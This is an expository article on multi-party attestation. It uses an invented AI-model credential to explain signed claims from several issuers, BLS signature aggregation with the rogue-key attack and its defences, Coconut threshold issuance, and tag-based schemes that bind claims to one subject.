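# Multi-party attestation: one credential carrying claims from several issuers

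## What is a credential whose claims the authority has not checked?

Multi-party attestation combines signed statements from several organisations into one digital credential. Each organisation is responsible for its own statement. The authority that issues or seals the credential signs it without checking whether each statement is true.

For most everyday credentials, the issuer has checked the claims. A driving licence comes from an office that has seen the driver's test result, and a degree certificate comes from the university that marked the exams. Digital versions that a computer can check now have a common format, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, calls them verifiable credentials. W3C's Herman (2025) announced on 15 May 2025 that version 2.0 of these specifications had become a full W3C standard, and W3C's *First Public Working Draft*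 of version 2.1 has followed. Much of the vocabulary for multi-party attestation comes from this work, although the W3C format has only one issuer for each credential.

### The roles

A claim is a statement about a subject, and an issuer is a party that makes and signs a claim. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) allows people, animals and things to be subjects. The holder keeps the credential and presents it to others. Holder and subject are often the same person, but a parent can hold a child's credentials and an owner can hold a pet's. Similarly, an AI developer holds a model's credentials, since the model cannot hold them itself. The relying party, which W3C calls the "verifier", reads the credential and acts on it. The sealing authority signs, registers or assembles the whole credential, and has no exact counterpart among the W3C roles.

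In an invented example, a developer has trained a large AI model on computers rented from two cloud providers. Provider A reports that the training used 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations on its machines, and Provider B reports 2 × 10^25 on its own. The developer reports the total, 6 × 10^25. An auditor reports that the model passed a named safety test, and a regulator states that the developer may deploy it. All five are issuers, the model is the subject, and the developer is also the holder. A registry, which none of the five controls, seals the credential. The relying party is a hospital group considering buying access to the model.

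### Four tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different one. For hash functions considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify a file. A model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but an issuer can sign a claim about "the file with this hash" without attaching the file. Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash.

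To sign a message, a signer uses a secret key to compute a short value from it, called the signature. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check whether the signature is valid for that message. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (Slamanig, 2025) gives the usual security requirement: an attacker who has the public key and signatures on any messages they choose still cannot produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. Neither signing nor checking depends on whether the message is true, so the signer can produce a valid signature on "6 × 10^25 operations" or "6 × 10^20 operations", whichever figure is correct.

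A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A customer could prove that the birth date on a government-signed credential makes them an adult without revealing the date. Similarly, the developer could prove that the two providers' signed figures add up to less than a legal limit without disclosing either figure. The proof covers only the signatures and the addition, so it would still be valid if Provider A had signed a figure that was too low.

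A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor hashes the code it loads there and signs a report of the result, so a distant party can learn which program is running on somebody else's computer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general pattern, called remote attestation. A device produces signed evidence about its own state, a separate checker (confusingly named the "verifier" in the paper) appraises that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the appraisal. Inside the device, each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. Nothing beneath the first layer can measure it, so claims about that layer typically rest on the word of an outside endorser, such as the manufacturer.

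NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists two definitions of "attestation". One is remote attestation, in which a party signs measurements stored in hardware and the requester validates both the signature and the measurements. The other, from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, is issuing a statement, after a decision, that something meets specified requirements. An organisation can do this by reviewing evidence, without a special chip. Gaia-X's *Attestation* page reproduces the ISO definition with two notes. The first is that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. The second is a distinction between first-party attestation, where an organisation declares something about its own product, and third-party attestation by an outsider.

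In the example, Provider A's figure might rest on signed hardware reports, while the developer's total is a first-party declaration and the auditor's result is a third-party judgement. The signatures on all three look alike, so the hospital has to find out separately what kind of evidence supports each claim.

### One authority, two authorities, several issuers

In an ordinary certificate, one authority checks a claim and then signs it. NIST likewise defines certification as verifying that a statement is correct and then issuing a certificate "as to its correctness". How much the authority checks can vary widely. For many website certificates, it confirms that the applicant controls the domain name but doesn't investigate the business behind it.

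An attribute certificate is useful when one authority knows who somebody is and another knows what that person may do. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010) compares an identity certificate to a passport and an attribute certificate to an entry visa. A different authority typically issues the visa, the visa expires sooner, and the traveller usually has to show a passport to get one. An attribute certificate contains no public key. It refers to the holder's identity certificate, for instance by issuer and serial number, and adds attributes such as a role, a group membership or a security clearance.

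Farrell and colleagues give two reasons for putting identity and permissions in separate certificates. First, permissions often change faster than identities (they mention validity periods of hours for permissions and months for identities), and an identity certificate that also carries a permission has to expire when the permission does. Second, the authority that vouches for identity is usually not entitled to decide permissions, so it would have to get them from the proper source. Their design allows several authorities, so one can issue a certificate for group membership and another can issue one for clearance.

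Multi-party attestation puts the claims of all these authorities into one credential. The W3C data model does not cover this directly, because it defines a credential as a set of claims by a single issuer. The closest equivalent is a presentation, which a holder assembles from one or more credentials for a particular relying party. *What's new in W3C Verifiable Credentials?* (Champin and Herman, 2025) gives the example of a diploma shown together with a work permit. The holder can assemble a different presentation for every reader, whereas a sealed credential has fixed contents and can also be compact, since one aggregate signature can replace all five issuers' signatures.

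The claims still have different lifetimes. Provider A's compute figure describes a past event, so its accuracy won't change, but the regulator may withdraw its permission next week. If it does, the whole credential is out of date unless the design lets a single claim lapse separately.

Slamanig also describes threshold issuance, which similarly involves several authorities. They share one signing key, and enough of them must cooperate to sign a single claim. In the example, each issuer has its own key and makes its own claim without needing anyone else to agree.

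### Origin, binding, accuracy and completeness

The hospital group may want to know four things about the credential, and a valid signature settles only one of them.

That one is origin, meaning who made a claim and whether the wording is still theirs. Suzuki and Abe (2026) state in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* that a signature establishes only that whoever controls the signing key signed the text, and that the text has not changed since. To conclude that Provider A made the claim, the hospital also needs a certificate or a list that ties the key to Provider A, and it has to assume that nobody has stolen the key.

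Binding means that all the claims concern the same subject. Without it, if the auditor tested a March version of the model and the developer now sells a June version, the developer could put the March test result next to the June compute figures, and every signature would still pass. Putting the claims in one credential or presentation does not prevent this. Sporny and colleagues allow the claims in a single credential to be about different subjects, and Champin and Herman mention a family's travel documents as a presentation that covers several people. Attribute certificates bind their claims by referring to one "passport". When several issuers work separately, each must sign under a shared value, called a tag, that belongs to one subject, and the scheme must reject any combination of claims signed under different tags.

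Cryptography cannot show whether a claim is accurate. Sporny and colleagues write that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein", and they leave each relying party to judge the claims by its own rules. Suzuki and Abe divide what remains after the signature check into interpretation and validation. Interpretation is working out what the claim means, such as whether "4 × 10^25 operations" includes training runs that the developer abandoned halfway. Validation is deciding whether to accept the claim, which here depends on whether Provider A's word is good enough for this purchase. They treat trust as an assumption that cannot be calculated, and they want systems to state such assumptions openly so that people know which one to revise when something goes wrong.

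Lists of approved issuers can help with that decision. Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1*, describe a planned W3C format for recording, for example, that an issuer is recognised to assess conformity with a certain standard. The hospital could learn from such a list that the auditor is recognised, but not whether this particular audit was any good. Somebody also has to run the list, and Termont and Esteves (2026), in *OpenID for European Digital Identity*, object to the European Union's official "trusted lists" because they expect economic and political incentives to decide who gets to take part.

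Completeness, finally, means that nothing relevant is missing. This conflicts with the usual aims of credential design. Alkhraishi and colleagues note that a holder may combine a credential with others or remove claims irrelevant in the context. Such selective disclosure protects the privacy of a job applicant, who has no need to show every exam mark, but a developer could use it to leave out an audit that its model failed. A seal over the whole set of claims makes later removals detectable, but the failed audit may never have reached the registry.

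The compute figures have a similar gap. When the developer reports a total, it also claims that there was no third provider. Providers A and B can each confirm their own share, and the shares add up to 6 × 10^25, but neither provider can see whether the developer rented machines elsewhere.

### Why an authority would leave claims unchecked

An authority can have ordinary reasons for sealing claims it has not checked. It may lack the expertise or standing to check them. Farrell and colleagues make this point about permissions, and it applies more strongly to the registry in the example, which has no instruments inside Provider A's data centres and no staff who could repeat a safety test. Checking also takes time and costs money. If the registry had to redo the work of five specialised organisations, it would need most of their skills, and the credential would arrive late.

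Confidentiality can prevent a check even when the registry has the resources to do it. The registry might need job logs and invoices to confirm the compute figures, but the providers may have promised to keep those private. Checking the audit thoroughly could expose details of an unreleased model. The registry can also seal a claim it has never read. The issuer gives it a hash of the claim plus some random padding, because a short number would otherwise be easy to guess, and later shows the text to the people entitled to see it.

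An authority that certifies a claim as true may also be liable for the damage if the claim is false. The registry promises much less because it states only that these five parties made these five claims. Whether a court would respect that limit depends on the law and the wording of the seal. The ISO note about legal guarantees is part of a definition, so it is unlikely to settle a lawsuit.

### What the issuers stand to gain

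All this matters more because each of the five issuers has an interest in what the hospital believes. The interests in this example are invented, but they are familiar kinds.

| Issuer | Claim | What it could gain from a false claim | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 4 × 10^25 operations on its machines | Keeps a large customer who would like a low figure | The trust of other customers; penalties |
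| Provider B | 2 × 10^25 operations on its machines | Trains models of its own, so a high figure could bring extra duties on a rival | The developer's business; a claim for damages |
| Developer | 6 × 10^25 operations in total | Lighter duties if the total is low, or more interest from investors if it is high | Its permission to deploy; fines |
| Auditor | The model passed a named test | More work from the developer, which pays its fee | Its reputation, and possibly its accreditation |
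| Regulator | The developer may deploy the model | Avoids a long review and a dispute with a powerful company | Public confidence, and blame if the model does harm |

The regulator's claim is unusual because a permission exists as soon as the regulator grants it. The claim can still mislead if the regulator granted the permission without checking that its own conditions were met, or has since withdrawn it while the old credential is still circulating.

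A conflicted issuer is one that gains when others believe a false claim or when a true one stays hidden. It can mislead without lying, as when an auditor finds a serious fault and signs nothing. The conflicts in the table do not cancel out. Provider A, the developer and the auditor all benefit from claims that please the developer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three issuers with no shared interest. Provider B has the opposite interest, but it can see only its own machines.

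## How can several issuers' signatures become one?

The simplest multi-party credential is a bundle. Each of the five issuers in the example signs its own claim, and the developer sends the hospital all five claims with their signatures. A bundle is already quite useful, and any more elaborate scheme has to improve on it.

### What a bundle achieves

The five signatures establish which issuer made each claim, and the issuers don't have to coordinate. They can sign in different months, with different signature algorithms, and without seeing one another's claims. If the regulator withdraws its permission, the other four claims remain valid. If a signature is invalid, the hospital knows whose it is. In a dispute with the auditor, the hospital can give a court the audit claim and its signature without disclosing the compute figures.

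Bećirović Ramić, Prazina and colleagues (2024), in *BLS-MT-ZKP*, call credentials that hold one claim each "atomic credentials". They consider these the most straightforward option but a poor one, because the holder has to manage many credentials and nothing binds the claims to one subject. A developer with five claims per model can easily manage that number. The lack of binding is more serious, although the hospital can catch obvious mismatches if every claim includes the hash of the model's weights.

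A bundle also has no boundary. If the developer drops one claim, the four that remain look just as complete as the five did.

### One Merkle root over all the claims

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle patented in 1979, reduces any number of claims to a single hash, called the root. The registry takes the five claims in order (Provider A, Provider B, developer, auditor, regulator), adds a different random string, or salt, to each, and hashes the results to get h₁ to h₅. It then hashes these in pairs until one value is left:

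a = hash(h₁, h₂)

b = hash(h₃, h₄)

c = hash(a, b)

root = hash(c, h₅)

The registry signs the root. To prove the audit result later, the developer sends the hospital the auditor's claim, its salt, and the three hashes h₃, a and h₅. The hospital hashes the claim with its salt to get h₄, then combines h₄ with h₃ to get b, b with a to get c, and c with h₅ to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, the claim was in the tree when the registry signed the root. The hospital learns nothing about the other four claims, because their hashes are salted.

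The proof takes 96 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Doubling the number of claims adds one hash, so a tree of 100 claims needs at most seven hashes and a tree of a million needs 20. Bećirović Ramić and colleagues also build the lowest layer of the tree from commitments that support zero-knowledge proofs about numbers, so the holder can prove that a hidden value lies in some range. This took seconds on an ordinary laptop for a small number of values.

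If only the registry signs the root, the hospital has to trust that the registry received each claim from its real issuer. To check this itself, the hospital needs the issuers' own signatures, which the tree can contain next to the claims. Bećirović Ramić and colleagues suggest instead having several issuers sign the root and merging their signatures into one. Their example is a university diploma that both the dean of the faculty and the rector of the university sign.

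This suits a diploma because both officials vouch for the whole document. It suits the five issuers less well, since the auditor would sign a root that covers compute figures it has never seen. The issuers could agree that signing the root means only that the signer's own claim is included, but every reader would have to know about that agreement. It is cleaner if each issuer signs its own claim and the signatures are merged afterwards.

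### Multiplying signatures together

The Boneh-Lynn-Shacham (BLS) signature scheme makes this possible. It works with points on elliptic curves. For the present purpose, it is enough to know that two points on the same curve can multiply to give a third, that g^x means the point g multiplied by itself x times, and that nobody knows a practical way to get back from g^x to x. (Many texts write the same operations as addition.)

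The scheme also needs a pairing, a function e that takes two points and returns a value in a third group. Its useful property is that an exponent can move from one side to the other:

e(P^x, Q) = e(P, Q)^x = e(P, Q^x)

Issuer i picks a random secret key skᵢ and publishes pkᵢ = g^skᵢ. To sign a message mᵢ, it hashes the message to a curve point H(mᵢ) and raises that point to the power skᵢ to get the signature sᵢ = H(mᵢ)^skᵢ. The hospital can check a single signature by testing whether e(sᵢ, g) = e(H(mᵢ), pkᵢ). Both sides equal e(H(mᵢ), g)^skᵢ if the signature is genuine.

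To aggregate, anyone multiplies the five signatures together:

s = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

This takes no secret, so the registry, the developer or a stranger could do it. The hospital then checks one equation:

e(s, g) = e(H(m₁), pk₁) × e(H(m₂), pk₂) × … × e(H(m₅), pk₅)

The equation holds because the pairing of a product is the product of the pairings. The left side splits into one pairing per issuer, e(H(mᵢ)^skᵢ, g), and moving the exponent skᵢ onto g turns each into e(H(mᵢ), pkᵢ). If the auditor never signed its claim, nobody else can compute the signature missing from the product.

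*BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) specifies the scheme. It is still an Internet Research Task Force draft, last revised on 6 July 2026, although large blockchains have used BLS for years. Checking an aggregate of n signatures takes n + 1 pairings, compared with 2n for checking the signatures one at a time, so the hospital in the example computes six pairings instead of ten. It still needs all five messages and public keys.

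Merging has drawbacks that the bundle doesn't have. If one of the five signatures is faulty, the equation fails without showing which one. The hospital also can't extract the auditor's signature from the product. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (Lie and Marsh, 2026) discusses this for blockchains that fine participants for signing contradictory statements. Such a system must either accept the complete aggregate, with its list of signers, as evidence or keep the individual signatures for as long as a dispute is possible. In the example, the hospital would have to show the court material from all five issuers, or the registry would have to keep the originals.

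The developer also can't hide a claim by simply leaving it out, because the equation uses every message. Instead, the issuers can sign salted hashes of their claims. The developer then gives the hospital all five hashes but only the claims it wants to reveal.

### The rogue-key attack

When all the signers sign the same message m, the check becomes much shorter:

e(s, g) = e(H(m), pk₁ × pk₂ × … × pk₅)

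Bouncy Castle's *Class BLS12_381ProofOfPossession*, the documentation of a cryptographic software library, describes this as a single check on the combined public key. It is fast, and unsafe without a further precaution. Suppose the developer and the auditor are both supposed to sign a Merkle root m, and the auditor refuses. The auditor's public key is pk_A = g^a, where only the auditor knows a. The developer proceeds as follows:

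1. It picks a random number x and announces pk_D = g^x / pk_A as its own public key.
2. The two keys now multiply to pk_A × pk_D = g^x.
3. It computes s = H(m)^x and presents this as the joint signature.
4. The hospital tests whether e(s, g) = e(H(m), pk_A × pk_D). Both sides equal e(H(m), g)^x, so the forgery passes.

The developer doesn't know the secret key behind its rogue public key, because that key is x − a and the developer never learned a, the auditor's secret key. A defence called proof of possession therefore requires each issuer to sign its own public key, using a separate hash function, before anyone accepts the key. The developer cannot produce that signature. The registry could check the proof once, when an issuer enrols. Boneh and colleagues leave the check to whoever calls the fast verification function, and warn that without it the scheme gives no protection against forged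 aggregates.

Requiring distinct messages also prevents the attack. If the auditor and the developer sign different messages, each public key pairs with a different curve point, so the two keys never multiply into g^x. The basic version of the scheme therefore rejects any aggregate with two equal messages. In a variant, each signer prepends its public key to the message, which makes the messages differ automatically. The five claims in the example already differ, so the attack would threaten the hospital only if the issuers signed a shared root.

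A related rule excludes the public key whose secret key is zero. Under that key, the same signature is valid for every message, so an issuer using it could later dispute which claim it had signed.

### When the issuers have to take turns

Some signature schemes allow only sequential aggregation. Provider A signs first and passes its signature to Provider B, which adds its own claim and signature, and so on until the regulator has signed. *Coconut* (Sonnino, Al-Bassam et al., 2018) points out that the signers then have to communicate with each other, which adds delay and overhead. It lists Pointcheval-Sanders signatures, from which its own credential scheme derives, among those with this restriction.

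Signing in turn could take five organisations a long time. If Provider B's lawyers take a month to approve its figure, the developer, auditor and regulator all wait. If an early claim is corrected, everyone after it has to sign again. Later signers also usually need to see the earlier claims, because they check the aggregate before adding to it, and the providers may not want the auditor to read their figures. A regulator would normally want to read the audit before it decides, but Provider B has no reason to wait for Provider A, and with BLS it doesn't have to.

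### Different claims, one claim, or one shared key

It is easy to confuse aggregation with other ways for several parties to produce one short signature.

| Method | What the parties sign | Keys | Who must take part | A use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate signature | A different message each | Each party has its own | Everyone whose claim appears | Five issuers sign five claims |
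| Multi-signature | The same message | Each party has its own | Everyone named as a signer | Both providers sign one statement of the total |
| Threshold issuance | The same message | Each party has a share of one key | Any t of the n parties | Any two of three agencies sign the permission |

In an aggregate signature or a multi-signature, each party contributes a signature that would be valid alone. A share in a classical threshold scheme is not a valid signature by itself (Ioffe and Malkhi, *QUASI*, 2026). The finished threshold signature also usually doesn't reveal which t parties took part, so the hospital would not know which two agencies had approved the model.

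### Coconut: signing a claim without seeing it

A system with a single issuer can produce forged credentials if that issuer turns dishonest, and no credentials if it goes offline. Threshold issuance protects against both. Sonnino and colleagues designed Coconut, a threshold scheme whose authorities can issue a credential without learning what it contains.

Suppose three agencies run Coconut, and any two of them can issue a credential. The developer wants them to certify its total compute, a number m, without disclosing m. A trusted party sets up the system by drawing two random straight lines, v and w. The agencies can also do this jointly, so that no single party knows the lines. The values at zero, x = v(0) and y = w(0), form the master key, which none of the agencies holds. Agency 1 receives the values of both lines at 1, agency 2 at 2, and agency 3 at 3. Two points determine a straight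 line, so any two agencies can together do what a holder of the master key could do, but one agency alone cannot. For a larger threshold t, the scheme replaces the lines with polynomials of degree t − 1.

Issuing the credential then takes four steps:

1. **Blinded request.** The developer computes a commitment to m, which fixes the number without revealing it, and hashes the commitment to a curve point h. It encrypts h^m with a key of its own. It sends the agencies the commitment, the encrypted value, and a zero-knowledge proof that both contain the same m and that m meets a stated condition, such as being below a legal limit.
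2. **Partial signatures.** Agency i checks the proof. The encryption method (ElGamal) allows anyone to raise the hidden value to a power or multiply it by something else without decrypting it. The agency raises the hidden h^m to its key share yᵢ and multiplies by h^xᵢ. The encrypted value is now h^(xᵢ + yᵢm), which is the agency's signature on a number it has not seen.
3. **Unblinding.** The developer decrypts each reply and obtains the partial signatures sᵢ = h^(xᵢ + yᵢm).
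4. **Aggregation.** On any straight line, v(0) = 2v(1) − v(2). With replies from agencies 1 and 2, the developer therefore computes s₁² / s₂, which equals h^(x + ym). Agencies 2 and 3 lead to the same value through s₂³ / s₃².

The finished credential consists of h and this combined signature. Before showing it, the developer raises both parts to a fresh random power, so two readers who compare what they received cannot tell that they saw the same credential. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that the hidden m meets whatever condition the reader wants to check.

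The point h has to come from the request. If credentials for m = 0 and m = 1 used the same h, someone holding both would have h^x and h^(x + y). Squaring the second and dividing by the first gives h^(x + 2y), a valid signature on m = 2 that no agency issued.

The agencies know only that m meets the condition in the proof, so they would also sign a false total if it was below the limit. Sonnino and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem in their petition system by having the authorities check a citizen's identity before they blindly sign her secret key. That works because the key can be any random number, so the authorities don't need to check its value. Someone would have to examine the evidence for a compute figure, because it can be false.

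Coconut also cannot collect different claims from different issuers. The partial signatures combine only if every agency uses the same h and m, so Provider A could not sign a compute figure with its key share while the auditor signed a test result with another. One version of the scheme puts several attributes into a credential, but each authority signs all of them. Bećirović Ramić and colleagues also observe that Coconut does not merge credentials from different groups of issuers into one presentation. Coconut spreads trust in a single claim across several authorities, which could suit the regulator's permission if the law required approval by several parties with opposed interests.

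A Coconut credential takes only 132 bytes, however many authorities or attributes there are. In tests, signing a hidden attribute took about 3 milliseconds and verification about 10. A client in London that asked ten authorities around the world for partial signatures waited about 600 milliseconds. The main inconvenience is that adding or removing an authority means generating all the keys again. Readers can then tell old credentials from new ones, which weakens privacy. If t authorities collude, they can forge credentials but still cannot trace the holders. *Scaling Distributed Ledgers and Privacy-Preserving Applications* (Sonnino, 2021) reports that a European project used Coconut for a petitions pilot in Barcelona and that a company called Nym adopted it for access to an anonymous network.

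### Does the saving matter for five issuers?

The example has four signing roles (cloud provider, developer, auditor and regulator) but five signatures, because there are two cloud providers. The totals below come from multiplying the single-key and single-signature sizes given by Boneh and colleagues and by Lie and Marsh. ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme, and the last three rows are schemes that should withstand quantum computers. BLS comes in two versions, one with short keys and one with short signatures.

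| Five issuers | Signatures (bytes) | Public keys (bytes) | Together (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, bundled | 320 | 160 | 480 |
| BLS with short keys, bundled | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| BLS with short keys, aggregated | 96 | 240 | 336 |
| BLS with short signatures, aggregated | 48 | 480 | 528 |
| Falcon-512, bundled | 3,330 | 4,485 | 7,815 |
| ML-DSA-44, bundled | 12,100 | 6,560 | 18,660 |
| SLH-DSA-128s, bundled | 39,280 | 160 | 39,440 |

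Aggregation saves at most 144 bytes compared with an ordinary ECDSA bundle, about the size of one text message. With short signatures instead of short keys, the aggregate is larger than the bundle. Boneh and colleagues recommend short keys because the public keys soon take up most of the space. If the hospital already has the keys, the saving rises to between 224 and 272 bytes, which is still a small fraction of the size of a two-page audit summary.

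Aggregation doesn't save time either. Boneh and colleagues report that verifying an ECDSA signature takes 79 microseconds on a typical laptop, so five take about 0.4 milliseconds. They report 2,700 microseconds for a BLS signature, which needs two pairings, so the six pairings for the aggregate take about 8 milliseconds. The bundle is faster, but by too little for anyone at the hospital to notice.

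At this scale, then, saving space is a poor reason to aggregate, but it becomes a better one when there are many more signatures. Boneh and colleagues mention certificate chains and internet routing, where a router receives one signature for every step of a path. Blockchains have the largest numbers of signatures. In Ethereum, a committee of 512 participants signs the same message, and the result is a single 96-byte signature plus 512 bits that mark who signed. Separate signatures would take 49,152 bytes. The public keys don't have to travel with the signature because everyone already has them.

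If Provider A had each of 20,000 processors sign its own usage report, the ECDSA signatures would take 1.28 megabytes, while a single aggregate signature would take 96 bytes. But the reports would all differ, so the hospital would still need every report and 960 kilobytes of public keys to check it. A Merkle root would be more practical if the hospital were willing to let somebody else check the individual signatures.

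Private presentation is another reason to merge signatures. In Coconut, the holder proves things about one combined signature, so the proof takes the same amount of work however many authorities were involved. This helps a citizen who wants to sign petitions without anyone linking one petition to another. The developer is selling a model under its own name, so it mainly needs to hide particular figures. Salted hashes or range proofs can do this without a merged signature.

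### Quantum-resistant aggregation in 2026

A powerful enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys behind BLS and ECDSA public keys and forge signatures. NIST finalised two replacements, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. It has also selected Falcon, whose final standard was due in late 2026 or early 2027, according to material that Lie and Marsh cite. *Quantum Disruption* (2025) notes that signatures in these three schemes cannot merge natively as BLS signatures can. Their signatures are also much longer than BLS signatures, so merging them would be more useful.

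One alternative is a succinct proof, a short proof that a whole list of signatures is valid. For 128 Falcon signatures, which take about 85,000 bytes, Lie and Marsh put the size of such a proof at around 60,000 bytes. The proof's size changes very slowly with the number of signatures, so a proof for five signatures would almost certainly be longer than the 3,330 bytes it replaced.

Squirrel and Chipmunk, two multi-signature schemes, do better with large groups. Squirrel reduces 1,024 signatures to roughly 36,000 bytes and Chipmunk to roughly 20,000, but all the signers must sign for the same time step, and the number of steps is fixed at the start. Lie and Marsh consider a family of hash-based multi-signatures the closest to a full replacement for BLS, and *Quantum Disruption* reports that the Ethereum Foundation plans to move toward them. Their merged signatures still take tens of kilobytes.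 Signers must also carefully track which one-time keys they have used, since restoring an old backup could lead them to use a key twice. Lie and Marsh know of no quantum-resistant scheme that matches BLS with certificates under a kilobyte and verification within 2 milliseconds.

Half aggregation, a more limited technique, keeps part of every signature and only speeds up checking. The combined signature still grows with the number of signers, but it preserves the evidence against each one.

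Ioffe and Malkhi make hash-based signatures smaller by giving each signer less to sign. They encode the statement with an error-correcting code, and each party signs only a few symbols of the result. A large enough group of parties signs so many of the symbols that nobody can alter the statement unnoticed. They aim to cut the size of each party's contribution by more than a factor of ten. But the method assumes that the honest parties have already agreed on one statement. If they sign two different statements in the same context, an attacker can combine their signatures to produce valid attestations for both.

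Much of this research is designed for blockchain committees, in which hundreds of parties sign one statement. The five issuers have five statements and few signatures, so a bundle is the practical choice for quantum resistance in 2026. A bundle also lets each issuer change to a new algorithm when it is ready, whereas a BLS aggregate requires all five to use the same one.

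## What ties the claims to one subject?

Splicing means combining genuine claims about different subjects so that they appear to describe one subject. Suppose the developer in the example also has a small model, which took 10^23 operations to train and passed the auditor's safety test. Nobody has tested the large model, which took 6 × 10^25. The developer presents the small model's audit to the hospital together with the large model's compute reports. Every signature verifies because each claim is genuine. If the auditor's claim identifies the model only as "the developer's model", the hospital can't tell that the audit was of a different model.

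Neither a bundle nor a BLS aggregate prevents splicing. Anyone can multiply BLS signatures together, even if they are about different subjects. Cryptographers have studied this problem mainly for people. For example, someone with a medical degree and someone else with a clean criminal record might pool their credentials to pass as a single qualified doctor. The usual solution is to give each person a tag and let signatures merge only if the issuers signed under the same tag. This solves only part of the problem for AI models, because one developer can hold the tags of all its models.

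### Pointcheval-Sanders signatures

Tags rely on a signature scheme from Pointcheval and Sanders (2016), in *Short Randomizable Signatures*. It uses the same kind of curves and pairing as BLS. An issuer's secret key is a list of random numbers x, y₁, …, yₙ. Its public key consists of X = g^x and Yᵢ = g^yᵢ for each i. To sign n claims m₁ to mₙ, each written as a number, the issuer picks a random curve point h and computes:

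signature = (h, s), where s = h^(x + y₁m₁ + … + yₙmₙ)

The hospital checks it with one equation:

e(h, X × Y₁^m₁ × … × Yₙ^mₙ) = e(s, g)

Both sides equal e(h, g) raised to the power x + y₁m₁ + … + yₙmₙ. The signature consists of two points, however many claims it covers, and takes 96 bytes on a commonly used curve.

As in Coconut, the holder can re-randomise the signature by raising both parts to a random power r. The new pair (h^r, s^r) passes the same check because s^r is h^r raised to the same secret exponent. Sanders and Traoré explain in *Compact Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential* that nobody can tell whether two such pairs came from the same original if the holder keeps at least one of the signed values hidden.

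The signature ties together all the claims that one issuer signed at one time. To remove the second claim, the developer would have to divide s by h^(y₂m₂), which it cannot compute without the issuer's secret key. Signatures from different issuers are a different matter because each issuer picks its own h. If Provider A and the auditor used the same h, the developer could multiply their signatures:

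h^(x_A + y_A m_A) × h^(x_B + y_B m_B) = h^(x_A + y_A m_A + x_B + y_B m_B)

Two issuers' signatures can be multiplied into one that passes a check against both public keys, but only if both signatures use the same point h. Coconut, by Sonnino and colleagues, relies on this. Adding a tag extends the method to issuers that make different claims.

### Signing under a tag

Someone with attributes from K issuers usually has to show K separate credentials. Hébant and Pointcheval (2020), in *Traceable Attribute-Based Anonymous Credentials*, propose replacing all K with one short credential, using aggregate signatures with tags that the holder can re-randomise. A later version, *Traceable Constant-Size Multi-authority Credentials*, allows for malicious issuers, including those that an attacker corrupts while the system is running and those that collude with dishonest holders.

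Mir and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 by also hiding which issuers signed. They gave two constructions. AtoSa adapts Pointcheval-Sanders signatures, and its claims are ordinary numbers, so it is fairly easy to prove that a hidden figure is below a legal limit. The other uses mercurial signatures, which let the holder disguise the signed message as well as the issuer's public key. These messages are usually curve points, which makes proofs about amounts harder.

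Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Trust*, build on AtoSa, and their formulas show how a tag works. Leaving out the part that deals with expiry, the procedure is as follows:

1. **The list.** The developer picks a secret number γ. It writes a list that contains u^γ (where u is a fixed public point) and every claim next to the public key of the issuer that will sign it. It hashes the list to a curve point h.
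2. **The tag.** The developer computes the tag T = h^γ. It sends the issuers the list, the tag and a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the γ behind both u^γ and T.
3. **Signing.** Each issuer hashes the list again to get h, checks the proof, and checks that its own claim and key are in the list. It then signs by computing sᵢ = T^(xᵢ + yᵢmᵢ).
4. **Merging.** The developer multiplies s₁ to s₅ to get s. The hospital checks that e(T, X₁Y₁^m₁ × … × X₅Y₅^m₅) = e(s, g).

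In the private version, the list contains encrypted claims, so Provider A can see that an auditor will sign something, but not what.

The developer might now try to combine the small model's audit with the large model's compute reports. The small model has its own list, which hashes to a point k, and its own tag k^c, under which the auditor has signed. To merge the audit with the reports, the developer must turn a power of k^c into the same power of h^γ, so it needs to know the exponent that turns k into h. Nobody knows that exponent, because both points came out of a hash function. The developer could instead send the auditor's old tag k^c to the two providers with the large model's list, but it would then have to prove that it knows the exponent that turns h into k^c, which it cannot do.

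The hash is essential because it prevents the developer from choosing the points itself. Otherwise, the developer could pick h = u² and k = u⁶, get the auditor's signature under k, and raise it to the power 1/3 to produce a valid signature under h.

### One claim per issuer

A tag becomes unsafe if an issuer signs two different claims under it with the same key. If the auditor signs one claim in March and another in June under the same tag, the developer can combine the two signatures to forge the auditor's signature on any claim, such as a pass in a test the auditor never ran. Coconut credentials for different values must not share a point h for the same reason.

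Schemes of this family, including those of Mir and colleagues, therefore have one of two restrictions. Either everyone must know all the claims and keys before the first issuer signs, or each issuer can sign only once per tag. Li and colleagues impose the first. The list in step 1 contains every claim, each key appears in it only once, and any change to the list gives a different h. An issuer can use several keys to make several claims about one subject.

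A fixed list seriously inconveniences the five issuers. The regulator wants to read the audit before it decides, but its decision has to be in the list before Provider A can sign. All five would therefore have to settle their claims before any of them signed. Adding a sixth claim, such as a second audit, would require a new list and new signatures from all five original issuers. Sanders and Traoré make a similar point about an aggregate scheme for several issuers, which they say assumes that the issuances are somewhat synchronized.

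If each issuer instead signs once per tag, the claims can arrive over several months, but each issuer has to keep a record of every tag it has signed under. An auditor that restored an old backup could lose the record of a tag, sign under it again and expose itself to the forgery above.

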